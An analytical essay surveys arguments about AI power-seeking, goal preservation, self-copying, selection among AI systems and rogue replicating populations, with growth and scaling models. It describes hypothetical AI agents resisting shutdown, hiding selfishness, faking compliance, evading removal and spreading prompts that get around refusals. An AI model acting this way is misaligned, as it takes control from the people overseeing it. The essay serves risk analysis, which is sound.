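Sia tends to preserve its desires, since a later version with different desires would often choose something that Sia likes less now. It also favours actions that allow more choices later. Suppose somebody offers Sia ten prizes, one a day, and it must take exactly one. The first prize has a one in ten chance of being its favourite, so on the first day it waits nine times out of ten.

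Gallow denies that a preference for having more choices later amounts to a drive to survive. Suppose an agent with random desires can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one in six risk of destruction. If it survives the roulette, it faces the same choice again. Playing leads to more possible choices, so the agent will probably play. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or greater intelligence.

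However, the prize game shows the limits of his result about pairs of actions. "Take the first prize" and "wait, then take the second" are equally likely to be the better plan, yet nearly all the best plans begin with waiting. If computing power opened up further plans in the same way, most random desires would favour getting it. Gallow's case therefore depends on his doubt that resources generally do this. In an online exchange, Gallow told critics that the assumption to challenge was his probability distribution over desires, and asked which one they would use instead.

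Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, works with weaker assumptions. He treats every way of swapping utilities among outcomes as equally likely, rules out no goals except complete indifference, and does not require the utilities to be independent. He measures an agent's power by the range of probabilities it can give to different outcomes. An agent with random goals is more likely to choose one position over another if the first offers everything the second does and something extra. If the first position widens the range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will accept some small risk to reach it. Money or computing power might widen the range in this way by raising the chance of success at anything the agent tried, though Tarsney admits the example involves "quite a bit of idealization".

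Real options are seldom so easy to compare, because each one usually opens some possibilities and closes others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can both rank every pair of options and predict which one an agent with random goals is more likely to choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. In another, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each.

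| The agent's goal | Expected utility if it can rule out one outcome | Expected utility if it can favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes are worth 1, one is worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1, three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that would accept every outcome but one wants to avoid that outcome, while an agent that would accept only one outcome wants to make it more likely. Nobody can say which position an agent would find more powerful without knowing which kind of agent it is.

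Much of the disagreement between Tarsney and Gallow comes from what they count as an outcome. Tarsney lets different courses of action lead to the same outcome, so one course can offer everything that another does. In Gallow's main results, every action has its own outcomes, because Sia may care how something came about. For example, an agent that wants to calculate digits of pi might object to taking a break to gather resources. Tarsney's model better fits a system that has learned to care only whether its program passes the tests, while Gallow's is closer to a system that has also learned not to use machines without permission.

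Tarsney accepts that agents could be averse to seeking power. He argues that if nothing is known about an agent, an aversion is no more likely than an attraction, so the overall tendency towards power may remain. But developers know something about the systems they train, and they try to make an aversion more likely. Tarsney concludes that convergence predicts most about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. It may predict rather little in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful agents have rivals and grabbing power is risky.

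### Tasks that come to an end

Many tasks stop benefiting from extra resources quite early. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia wants only to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Stopping to develop new technology or hoard resources would delay the delivery.

The standard reply is that no plan is certain to succeed, and more resources could always raise the chances a little. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, gives the example of a powerful system whose task is to dust exactly one room. Even if its goal included sparing the furniture, it might consume a large share of the world's resources by repeatedly checking its work.

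As with Bostrom's 32 paperclips, the agent eventually stops checking only if checking has some downside for it. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the room is still dusty, and each check halves that chance. The first check raises the probability of success by 0.5 percentage points, the sixth by about 0.016 and the seventh by about 0.008. If the agent considers each check as bad as a 0.01 percentage point drop in the probability of success, it stops after six, but if checks have no downside, it never stops. A limited goal therefore restrains an agent only if the agent also has some reason to stop, such as a deadline, a bill or a reluctance to use what belongs to others.

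The same arithmetic applies to copies made as insurance against failure. A machine with a 10 percent chance of failing in a year has roughly a 1 in 83,000 chance of failing in any given hour. For a one-hour task, a second copy on a chip that rents for $2 an hour would be worth its price only if failure cost more than about $166,000. Few one-hour tasks are worth that much, and people can usually restart them. The argument is weaker for an agent that keeps a business or a website running indefinitely, because the risk of failure adds up over the years.

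### Why a successor could be a threat

Salib's main argument applies the case for AI risk to AI systems themselves. If people have reason to worry that a more capable system would have different goals from theirs, then an AI system has the same reason to worry about creating a more capable successor. The argument applies even if AI systems only act as though they fear or want things.

In his example, developers reward a system for making paperclips, and during training it comes to value bending metal into paperclips. The system then trains a successor with the same reward. The successor discovers that casting paperclips is more efficient and comes to value casting. It makes more paperclips, so it is an improvement by the developers' standard. But the original values bending, so it sees the successor as wasting metal. Each now has a reason to destroy the other. To prevent this, the original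 would have to find its own goals among billions of parameters and transfer them to the successor, which is one of the main problems human researchers face in aligning AI.

Salib expects AI systems to become able first to recognize this danger, then to improve themselves, and last to align a successor. He therefore predicts that progress would level off for a time at roughly human-level capabilities, "at least if AIs have their way". He acknowledges that people might push ahead regardless.

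The argument also assumes that a system would protect its present goals. Gallow's result on preserving desires partly supports this, but *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

Little of Salib's argument applies to an exact copy. In his example, the danger is that training gives the successor new goals. Copying a file of weights involves no training, so the copy starts with whatever goals the original had, even if nobody, including the original, can tell what they are.

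Salib accepts that exact copies of an AI system would have identical goals, but he gives two reasons to doubt that copying would serve those goals. Large groups, such as companies and governments, often act in ways that diverge from their members' goals. And a system that wants to make paperclips itself would compete with its copies for metal. He thinks AI systems will probably have goals about their own actions by default, because training usually has to reward a system for what it does. A system rewarded whenever anyone made a paperclip would learn very little.

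That inference is weaker than it first appears. Rewarding a system for its own work could teach it to value the result, such as a program that runs, just as well as it could teach it to value having written the program itself. Developers of language models also commonly run many sessions of the same weights in parallel and update the weights using all the results, which gives a model little obvious reason to favour one session over another. Salib offers no test of which kind of goal trained systems acquire. He notes that an exact copy may be easier to cooperate with than a stranger, because an agent can partly infer the copy's plans from its own.

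### Copies that grow apart

Copies that start with the same goals may not keep them. In the LessWrong essay *Questions about "formalizing instrumental goals"*, Neyer (2022) imagines an AI that copies itself from one data centre to another and runs in both. As the hardware wears out, each copy concludes that the other is damaged and behaving incorrectly. Neither has an obvious way to prove that it is the healthy one. The original could build a kill switch into its copy, but that helps only if the original never goes wrong itself.

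Aaro Salosensaari, commenting on the essay, adds that copies need different inputs to be useful, and that these inputs will lead them into different and unforeseen states. This divergence is limited in present language-model agents because reading text doesn't change a model's weights. The differences build up in the memory that the harness keeps, so erasing that memory returns a copy to its starting point. Divergence would be harder to undo in an agent that kept learning by changing its weights.

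An agent could also give each copy one job and delete the copy afterwards. Salosensaari proposes an even more cautious design, in which a helper with limited abilities can prove its goals are still compatible and shuts down willingly when it has finished. He points out that designing such a helper looks very much like the alignment problem, which people have not solved.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo, replying to Neyer, wrote that he might not fully trust copies of himself but would trust them "way more than the rest of the world". Another commenter, Donald Hobson, suggested that three copies could settle disputes by majority vote. Voting would expose a single copy with a faulty memory chip, but not a flaw in the weights, because all three copies would share it.

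### Dependence on people

Neyer mainly criticizes the model of Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in which the agent knows everything, exists apart from its resources and never has to replace them. He argues that each simplification is harmless alone but that together they hide the dangers a real system would face. A real system runs on processors, cables, cooling pumps and power supplies, all of which eventually break, and it relies on people to make and replace them.

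Such a system would need to know which parts of the world it depends on. If it unknowingly took apart the power station that supplied its electricity, it would destroy itself, whereas protecting a power station it didn't need would only mean forgoing some resources. Its dependencies become harder to trace as it grows, so Neyer thinks the safest policy may be to assume that they reach very far and to support the people and organizations around it.

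Hobson objects that the argument is inconsistent because it treats people as helpers worth protecting, even though their goals differ entirely from the system's, but treats an exact copy as a rival too dangerous to create. Neyer could answer that the system already depends on people, whereas a copy is an extra risk that it can decline. That explains why a system might not make a copy it didn't need, but it doesn't cover cases where a copy and a person could do the same job. In those cases, Ngo's point about trust favours the copy.

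Ngo and Hobson also doubt that AI's dependence on humans would last. Ngo thinks the essay argues well against killing people suddenly, but not against gradually automating their work, and he notes that many rulers obtained cheap labour through slavery. Hobson expects an advanced AI to replace its human suppliers with self-replicating robots. Neyer, who worked on data-centre reliability at Google, replies that even getting a robot to re-seat optical cables reliably is very hard, and that a system would gain little by rebuilding a global supply chain that already exists. He suggests watching for a sealed data centre that repairs itself and needs only discarded electronics from outside.

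Hobson's case relies on machines that nobody has built, so Neyer's argument is stronger for now. But dependence on suppliers gives a system a reason to protect chip factories and power stations, not a reason to leave spare chips alone. A system could gather resources and support its suppliers by buying more from them. It would also have to understand its dependence to act on it, and Salosensaari describes a system that doesn't. That system copies itself into every available data centre, leaves itself no free computing power, and damages people's ability to produce more.

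## The argument that copies can spread whatever a system wants

An AI system could become common without having any reason to copy itself. Computer viruses have no goals, yet some have spread to many machines because their code copied itself effectively. If some AI agents leave more copies than others, for whatever reason, they will make up a growing share of the total. Gallow's and Thorstad's objections to instrumental convergence concern what an agent would choose, so they don't apply to this argument, which depends on who or what determines which agents multiply.

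### Selection without intention

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023), an AI safety researcher, argues that evolution will shape AI systems much as it shaped animals. He takes the conditions for natural selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin. Individuals must differ (variation), later ones must resemble earlier ones (retention), and some kinds must spread faster than others (differential fitness). These conditions don't require genes or desires, and web browsers, which have neither, meet them. Internet Explorer died out and Chrome spread because people preferred browsers that worked better, and Microsoft later built a browser on the technology behind Chrome.

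AI systems meet the conditions too. Companies adapt models to different tasks, build new versions from old ones and drop those that fail. Hendrycks adds that retention doesn't require exact copying, because a new system can resemble an older one by imitating it or by learning from the same data.

He expects selection to favour selfish systems, meaning those whose behaviour spreads their own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not they intend it. In his main example, one company tells its agent never to break the law and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has all the options of the first and a few more, so it will generally do better, and rivals will copy it. Agents that persuade people not to switch them off would gain in the same way. This could happen quickly, because a generation of software can last minutes while a human generation lasts decades.

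Hendrycks' conclusion is strongest where law enforcement is weak. In the example, extra options help an agent's owner only if breaking the law is profitable, which depends on how often the authorities detect violations and how heavily they punish them.

### Breeding and going feral

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dogs also meet the conditions, since they vary, inherit traits, and differ in how many offspring they leave. Yet many breeds became meek and obedient because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks starts from a broad definition of natural selection, which includes breeding, and then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, where nobody chooses which individuals reproduce.

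Biologists usually judge whether a population is domesticated by who controls its reproduction. Animals that escape and choose their own mates have gone feral. By this test AI systems are domesticated, because people decide which models to train, release and withdraw. GPT-5, for example, did not evolve from GPT-4 through competition with other models in the wild. Engineers also make large planned changes and borrow ideas from one another's systems, whereas natural selection mostly works on small variations within separate lines of descent.

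Boudry and Friederich point out that something domesticated can still be dangerous. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill.

A system that understood how people were selecting it might hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich find this argument close to circular, since a system must already be somewhat selfish to want to hide its selfishness. But evolution normally preserves traits that first arose by accident, and training could accidentally make a system somewhat selfish. They argue more convincingly that for selfishness to build up by evolution, each generation would have to be slightly more selfish than the last without prompting developers to select against it.

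Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, make a similar distinction in *Evolvable AI* between "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. But they think the comparison with farm animals is falsely reassuring. Farmers select for traits like milk or fur, which don't affect how easily people can control the animal, whereas developers select for intelligence, which narrows the gap between AI and people that makes control possible.

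Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that chess programs have become far better than the best human players without becoming any harder to control. The comparison is weak because a chess program can only choose moves, while an agent that can run commands and spend money can affect whether it keeps running and how many copies of it exist.

Müller and colleagues also object that no single breeder is in charge of open-weight models. A developer may select for docility, then a platform for engagement and a criminal for skill at hacking. Boudry rightly answers that selection by many breeders is still not blind. He also expects a variety of selectors to make convergence on one selfish type less likely, because thousands of farmers and dog owners with different tastes produced different crops and breeds. But different breeders can still favour the same trait if it serves all their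 purposes. For example, an agent that keeps working when somebody closes one of its accounts might suit both the platform and the criminal.

Some experiments have tested blind selection inside computers. In Tierra, a program that Müller and colleagues discuss, small pieces of code copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, with nobody choosing the winners. Parasites evolved, and so did parasites of those parasites. Tierra's organisms live in a closed environment and are far simpler than a language model, so the result shows only that blind selection can work in software. Müller and colleagues think some AI research is moving closer to blind selection, and cite the Darwin Gödel Machine, which uses a language model to rewrite coding agents and keeps the promising versions. Boudry points out that the agents' success depends mostly on coding tests that people chose, which makes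 the process a form of breeding.

In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues add that breeding itself can go wrong, because people can judge a complex system only by its behaviour, and tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also cite experiments in which agents copied themselves, but grant that this ability is "not yet a consequence of evolution". In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (2026), Rana and Singh call for measurable signs that a deployment has become able to evolve, because regulators cannot otherwise tell a breeder setting from an ecosystem.

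The two sides disagree mostly about how near the danger is. Boudry thinks some AI systems will probably go feral eventually, by accident or because somebody releases them. He rejects instrumental convergence in an essay for Human Progress, but writes there that self-replicating AI should probably be banned.

### When selection would favour helpful systems

Selection among AI systems won't necessarily work against people, even when nobody directs it. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models lineages of AI instances. A helpful instance uses some of its resources to serve people, while a self-directed one uses everything to replicate itself, so in normal times the self-directed instances multiply faster. But instances in a lineage share weights and infrastructure, so one fault can disable all of them at once, and people may then choose to restore the ones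 that helped them.

Invented figures show how this can favour helpfulness. Suppose the number of self-directed instances doubles in each normal period, and the number of helpful ones grows by half. A shared failure destroys every self-directed instance, but people restore all the helpful ones. In the mixed lineage, each new generation again splits evenly between the two kinds of behaviour.

| Lineage | Growth in a normal period | Growth in a failure | Size after nine normal periods and one failure, starting from 1 |
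|---|---|---|---|
| All self-directed | × 2 | × 0 | 0 |
| All helpful | × 1.5 | × 1 | 38 |
| Half and half | × 1.75 | × 0.5 | 77 |
| All self-directed, but able to restore itself | × 2 | × 1 | 512 |

The mixed lineage does better than either pure one because its helpful half works as insurance. This advantage disappears if self-directed instances can restore themselves, as in the last row, or if people cannot tell the two kinds apart and restore both.

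Lo and Zhao find several ways for helpfulness to decline. A growing AI population can spread a limited supply of human help too thinly. Checking which systems deserve help takes effort, and people who skip it still benefit from other people's checking. Penalties for self-directed behaviour encourage real compliance only within a certain range, because very strong penalties can make evading them or faking compliance more advantageous than complying. Even where selection favours some helpfulness, it may favour too little for the human population to survive.

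Lo and Zhao studied a model and don't claim to have measured any of its quantities in real AI systems. Still, their results expose an assumption in Boudry and Friederich's comparison with domestic animals, which is reassuring only while people control reproduction. In the model, selection itself can favor systems that need people less.

### How fast a population of copies would grow

Once copies multiply without anyone's permission, their number depends on how fast they appear, how fast they disappear and how many machines they can use. A simple equation of a kind that ecologists use for animal populations combines the three:

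dN/dt = bN(1 − N/K) − dN

N is the number of working copies, and dN/dt is the rate at which that number changes, here per day. K is the number of machines that could each run a copy. The birth rate b is how many new copies each copy makes per day while nearly all those machines are free. The term 1 − N/K is the share of machines still free, so copying slows as they fill up. The removal rate d, in the last term, is the share of copies that stop each day because an owner deletes them, a company closes their accounts or their money runs out. (The d in dN/dt is only the notation for a rate of change.)

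Take invented values of b = 0.5 and d = 0.1 a day, with K = 10,000 machines. At first the population grows by about 0.4 copies per copy per day and doubles every 1.7 days. Growth stops when new copies only just replace the lost ones:

N = K(1 − d/b) = 10,000 × (1 − 0.1/0.5) = 8,000

Starting from one copy, the population reaches half this ceiling in about 22 days. Changing the values shows which of them matter most.

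| Invented case | Ceiling | Time from one copy to half the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| b = 0.5, d = 0.1, K = 10,000 | 8,000 | 22 days |
| Half as many machines (K = 5,000) | 4,000 | 21 days |
| Removal three times as fast (d = 0.3) | 4,000 | 41 days |
| Removal four times as fast (d = 0.4) | 2,000 | 76 days |
| Removal faster than copying (d = 0.6) | None: the population dies out | Never |

Halving the number of available machines halves the maximum number of copies but hardly delays their spread. Removing copies faster lowers that maximum and also slows growth. Defenders don't have to catch every copy, as long as they remove copies faster than new ones appear. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, one of the institutes behind *Evolvable AI*, calls for a stricter standard, "absolute and complete" human control of AI reproduction.

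The equation leaves out luck, which matters while there are few copies. With these values, the line descended from a single copy has a 20 percent chance (d/b) of dying out early because removals happen to come before births. If ten copies are released and their fates are independent, the chance that all ten lines die out is about one in 10 million.

It also treats all copies as alike, so it describes growth but not selection. Suppose one copy in a thousand is harder to find, so defenders remove 5 percent of these copies each day but 10 percent of ordinary ones. Both kinds copy themselves equally fast and compete for the same machines, so crowding slows them equally. The ratio of hard-to-find copies to ordinary ones then grows by about 5 percent a day, and hard-to-find copies make up half the population after 138 days. If defenders remove ordinary copies at twice that rate but hard-to-find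 ones no faster, this takes only 46 days.

Müller and colleagues compare this effect to antibiotics, which kill ordinary bacteria and leave the resistant ones to multiply. They argue that imperfect containment selects most strongly for the ability to get around it. In the equation, the danger passes only if resistant systems, too, are removed faster than they copy themselves.

This kind of selection needs variation, and exact copies of a weight file don't vary. Boudry and Friederich class most computer viruses as marginal cases of natural selection because they likewise multiply without mutating. For copies to evolve, somebody would have to alter them, or they would have to alter themselves, for example by further training or by rewriting their harness. Boudry and Friederich add that an agent that planned its own changes would no longer be evolving blindly. That affects whether we can predict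 its traits from biology, but it is no reason to think the agent would spread more slowly.

Boudry expects an arms race rather than a catastrophe. Some computer viruses already change their own code to escape detection, yet defenders have kept up for decades, and parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. The record is encouraging, but these viruses cannot plan or earn an income. An agent that could do both might speed up its own copying in ways that they cannot.

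### What copies would have to earn

The birth rate of a copy that rents its hardware depends on how much it earns beyond its rent. At Hyperstack's price, a copy that fits on one chip pays $48 a day. Suppose, again with invented earnings, that it makes $72 a day. It then saves $24 a day, and after two days it can pay for the first day of a second copy. This gives a b of roughly 0.5, as in the example above. If its income fell to $60 a day, it would need four days, and b would drop to 0.25. Below $48 a day, it could not cover its own rent.

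Each copy would also probably earn less as the number of copies grew, because they would compete for the same customers or fraud victims. A population of 100,000 such copies would have to earn $4.8 million a day, or about $1.75 billion a year, just to pay rent. The market for their work could therefore limit their numbers before the supply of chips does.

The problem is greater for larger models. Kimi K3 on 32 chips must earn about 32 times as much as the small model to break even. It is more capable, so it may well earn more, but it would have to be far more productive than the small model to multiply as fast.

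A copy could avoid rent by breaking into other people's machines, but it would be removed more often, because the owner of a hacked server wants it back, while a cloud company has little commercial reason to disconnect a paying customer. Renting is also risky, because whoever runs the machines may be able to read the files on them. A dishonest employee could copy the weights and sell them, which would spread the model further without any effort by the agent.

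### Copies that people release on purpose

People could start such a population deliberately by telling an agent to copy itself and giving it money. The agent would only need to be able to follow the instruction, without any desire to spread or history of selection. *Rogue Replication Timeline*, a work of speculative fiction with forecasts attached, describes how this might happen. It branches off from *AI 2027*, another scenario of rapid AI progress.

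In the story, a developer releases the weights of a sufficiently capable model in mid-2026. Some people run it with poor safeguards, while others send it out with cryptocurrency and orders to replicate. About 100,000 instances are operating beyond anyone's control by November 2026, and about 1 million by early 2027. In reality, as of early October 2026, nobody appears to have reported such a population.

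The scenario divides the 100,000 instances by what they are doing:

| Activity | Share | Instances |
|---|---|---|
| Earning money | 70% | 70,000 |
| Cyberwarfare | 20% | 20,000 |
| Miscellaneous goals, from helping people to spreading a message | 7% | 7,000 |
| Destructive goals | 3% | 3,000 |

These shares are guesses, but the reasons for them closely follow the selection argument. Money-making agents dominate because their owners give them starting funds and they spend most of their effort on earning income, which buys more copies. Cyberwarfare agents come second because states pay for them. Destructive agents stay rare because defenders go after them first, but they never disappear because some agents of the other kinds turn destructive.

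Governments in the story could end the outbreak only by shutting down most data centres, which would cost too much, so they make cloud companies check customers' identities instead. The companies resist because they profit from the rogue agents, and many agents get past the checks with stolen identities or human accomplices. In the growth equation, these measures reduce b and raise d, but not enough to push d above b.

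The scenario also has a K, a "saturation" level beyond which further growth becomes difficult. Its author told a reader who expected larger effects that agents near human level would need so much computing power that their population could reach a few million at most. These are instances, so a million of them need not be a million copies in the strict sense. A scenario of this kind is weak evidence about what will happen, but it shows that a large population of copies requires neither instrumental convergence nor thousands of generations of evolution if people supply the instruction and the first payment.

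### Agents that pass on only a prompt and memory

An agent can also spread without moving any weights, by passing its prompt and stored memory to another session of a model. Each agent then needs an account with an AI company and a cheap computer to run the harness. The number of suitable machines hardly matters in this case, and K becomes the number of accounts that agents can open and pay for.

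The prompts and notes that agents pass on are better suited to evolution than a weight file. Under Hendrycks' account, a successor only has to resemble its predecessor, and this text changes easily as agents rewrite it. It can also change too much, since models lose facts when they write notes, as Goyal and Ray found. Copies without the instruction to copy leave no successors, so a line of agents would end if its members kept losing that instruction. With a copying rate of b = 0.5 and a death rate of d = 0.1, the line could grow only if more than one handover in five preserved it.

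These agents are also easier to stop. A company that recognizes the prompt can block every agent using it at once, which is the kind of shared failure Lo and Zhao describe. An agent that could switch to another company's model, or to an open-weight model on a rented chip, would keep running after the block. Zhao and Zhao moved an agent between two companies' models, which shows that the switch is technically possible, although people carried it out.

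Selection would act on the text of the prompts, while the model kept the behaviour its developer trained into it. A model that refuses to commit fraud may refuse under any of these prompts, so the prompts most likely to spread would be those that get around the refusal or reach a model that doesn't refuse. A reader of Boudry's essay observed that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them, because they descend from animals that people bred. A model whose weights escaped would likewise start with its trained behaviour, but a prompt that moved to a different model would not carry that behaviour with it.

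## The argument that serial work and coordination cap what extra copies add

A thousand copies of an AI system don't necessarily get a thousand times as much done as one. They may come close if each copy serves its own customers, because those jobs are independent. But copies that share one job, such as writing a large program or finding a better way to train models, have to wait for each other's results and keep each other informed. Computer engineers worked out formulas for both limits decades ago, when they began to link processors together. Researchers have recently started to test these ideas on teams of AI agents.

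### Amdahl's law

Suppose a job takes one copy 100 hours. For 5 of those hours, each step needs the result of the step before, so the work can't be divided. The other 95 hours of work can be split among copies working at the same time. Ten copies finish that part in 9.5 hours, so the whole job takes 14.5. A hundred copies need 5.95 hours and a thousand need about 5.1, but no number of copies can finish in less than 5.

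To generalize, let s be the serial fraction, the share of the job whose steps must come one after another, and let N be the number of copies. If one copy takes time T, then N copies take

time = sT + (1 − s)T/N

The speed-up is the time one copy takes divided by the time N copies take. T cancels out, which leaves Amdahl's law:

speed-up = 1/(s + (1 − s)/N)

As N grows, the term (1 − s)/N shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/s.

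| Serial fraction | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 1.98 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 5% | 6.9 times | 16.8 times | 19.6 times | 20 times |
| 1% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 91 times | 100 times |
| 0.1% | 9.9 times | 91 times | 500 times | 1,000 times |

Extra copies become poor value well before the speed-up reaches its limit. If each copy runs on its own chip, rented at $2 an hour, the 100-hour job costs $200 with one copy. With 100 copies it costs $1,190, because most of them sit idle on rented chips during the serial hours. With 1,000 copies it costs about $10,200 and finishes only 51 minutes sooner than with 100.

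The law is named after Gene Amdahl, an engineer at IBM. His paper *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities* (1967) argued for continuing to build fast single computers, in answer to "prophets" who had claimed for over a decade that only many linked computers could bring real progress. According to HPCwire's *Compilers and More* (2015), Amdahl estimated that about 40 percent of the instructions in real programs were sequential. He thought engineers might halve that share but would probably never cut it to a third of its size, and he estimated that the greatest possible speed-up was between five and seven times. The formula has held up better than that estimate, which John Gustafson far exceeded in the 1980s. Gustafson objected that people with more processors usually take on bigger jobs.

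A post on the software blog Wide Awake Developers (2018) describes the extreme case, a job with no serial part, as "not a job but several". Copies that play separate games of chess or serve separate customers are doing several jobs. Amdahl's law therefore limits how quickly copies can finish a shared job, but not how many copies can exist or how many unrelated tasks they can do.

Agents' work has serial steps at several levels. A language model normally writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. An agent repairing a program has to see the result of one test before choosing the next repair. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) argues that some problems are inherently serial, such as simulating physical systems and making a sequence of decisions. If a billiard ball hits ten others in turn, for example, the angle of each collision depends on the one before, so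 a second computer can't start from the fifth collision while the first works out the earlier ones.

Experiments in the physical world add delays that computing power can't remove. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, an essay by a computational neuroscientist, accepts that an AI would learn faster by making many copies of itself and pooling what they learn, but argues that each copy would still have to wait for its own actions and measurements. The waiting matters most when the result of one experiment determines what the next should be. If the experiments don't depend on each other, copies can run them at the same time, so a thousand copies with enough laboratory equipment could finish a thousand month-long tests of known chemicals in one month.

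Human work can also be the serial step. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) models how much human effort AI-assisted work requires, and it treats the novel part of a task like the serial fraction in Amdahl's law.

However, the serial fraction can change. Recurrent neural networks, an older kind of language model, had to process a training text one word after another. Transformers, which largely replaced them, can process all the words at once. Researchers lowered the serial fraction by changing the design, and adding processors to the old design would not have had that effect.

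### The cost of working together

Amdahl's law assumes that copies can divide the work and combine their results without any effort. Neil Gunther, who studies computer performance, added a cost for coordination. His company's guide, Performance Dynamics' *How to Quantify Scalability*, traces the idea to a paper of 1993, in which he called it the "super serial" model. It is now known as the universal scalability law:

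output compared with one copy = N/(1 + a(N − 1) + cN(N − 1))

If c is zero, the formula becomes Amdahl's law, with a as the serial fraction. Gunther (2008) later gave the formula a basis in queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines. *Optimal Scalability-Aware Allocation of Swarm Robots* (2025) applies the formula to groups of robots and describes a as competition for shared resources and c as the overhead of maintaining consistency and coordination.

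For AI agents, *a* stands for the time they spend waiting for something they share, such as a file that only one agent may edit at a time, a server that runs everyone's tests, or a lead agent that must approve each change. The wait grows in proportion to the number of agents in line.

The number c stands for the effort agents spend keeping one another informed. If one agent renames a function in a shared program, every agent that uses the function has to find out. Ten agents form 45 pairs, a hundred form 4,950 and a thousand form 499,500, so this effort grows roughly with the square of the team's size. It hardly matters for a small team but outweighs everything else once the team is large enough.

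Take a = 0.05 and c = 0.0001, which are invented values.

| Copies | Output without coordination costs (c = 0) | Output with coordination costs (c = 0.0001) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 times one copy | 6.9 times one copy |
| 97 | 16.7 | 14.4 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 6.6 |
| 10,000 | 20.0 | 0.95 |

Output peaks at about 97 copies. With 1,000 copies the team achieves less than half as much as with 97, and 10,000 copies together do slightly less than one copy working alone. The position of the peak follows from dividing the top and bottom of the formula by N. The bottom then contains only two terms that change with N, (1 − a)/N and cN, and their sum is smallest when they are equal:

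best number of copies = √((1 − a)/c) = √(0.95/0.0001) ≈ 97

Better communication therefore raises the number of copies that can usefully work together but adds little to their total output. Cutting c to a quarter doubles the best number to 195 but raises peak output only from 14.4 to 16.7. Halving a instead leaves the best number almost unchanged, at 99, but raises peak output to 22.4. In this example, an AI with many copies would gain more from reducing the time they spend waiting in line than from improving their communication.

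Agents can reduce the number of messages by routing them all through a single coordinator. A thousand agents then need only about a thousand connections instead of half a million. But the coordinator can handle only a limited number of messages at a time, so the agents may have to wait. Using a coordinator therefore lowers c but may raise a. Large human organizations reduce this problem with layers of managers, and AI agents could do the same.

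*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) proposes a different adaptation of Amdahl's law, which includes a multiplier for how efficiently the team organizes its work. It argues that agents lose some efficiency because they coordinate in ordinary language, which is vaguer than the fixed signals that processors exchange. In this version, each extra agent adds less than the last but always adds something, whereas under Gunther's law extra agents eventually reduce total output. The paper offers its formula as a rule of thumb, so experiments are needed to determine which version fits.

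### What happens in teams of agents

The broadest study so far, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), compared single agents with teams in 260 configurations, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It tested four kinds of team. In independent teams, the agents worked alone and a program joined their answers without checking them. In centralized teams, a lead agent divided the work and checked the results. In decentralized teams, the agents debated with one another. Hybrid teams had a lead agent and some direct discussion between agents.

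The table shows a single agent's average success rate and how much higher or lower the rates were for the best and worst kinds of team.

| Task | Single agent | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office work | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Terminal commands | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
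| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

Teams did well at financial analysis because the work divides naturally. One agent could read the news, another could read the company's filings, and a third could study its operations, before the lead agent combined their findings. In Minecraft, a single agent could craft an item in three steps: look up the recipe, place the materials and craft. Centralized teams assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check the inventory. Every agent could already see the inventory, and only the last agent did anything necessary.

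Teams also tended to help less when a single agent was already good at the task, and they generally stopped helping once its success rate passed about 45 percent. Of the patterns Kim and colleagues found, this one held up best when they repeated their analysis with stricter statistics. The threshold is approximate, since some teams gained slightly on office work, where single agents were well above 45 percent. The models tested all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones exceed 45 percent on more tasks. If the pattern holds for them, teams would add less on those tasks and be worth their cost mainly on harder ones.

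Kim and colleagues gave each team the same total computing budget as a single agent, so every extra agent left less for the others. This is a fair test of whether several agents make better use of one machine, but a harsh test of self-copying, because a copy in the strict sense comes with its own hardware. The study also measured how often agents succeeded, whereas Amdahl's law concerns speed.

Their estimate of coordination overhead is also weak, because it combines teams with different structures. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average, a centralized team 27.7 and a hybrid team 44.3. They fitted the curve turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724, where n is the number of agents, so doubling a large team multiplies the turns by about 3.3. They concluded that under a fixed budget there is a "hard resource ceiling" at three or four agents. But at three agents, independent teams averaged 11.4 turns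 and decentralized ones 26.1, so structure accounts for part of what looks like an effect of size. In separate runs with up to nine agents, one of Google's smaller models did best with seven.

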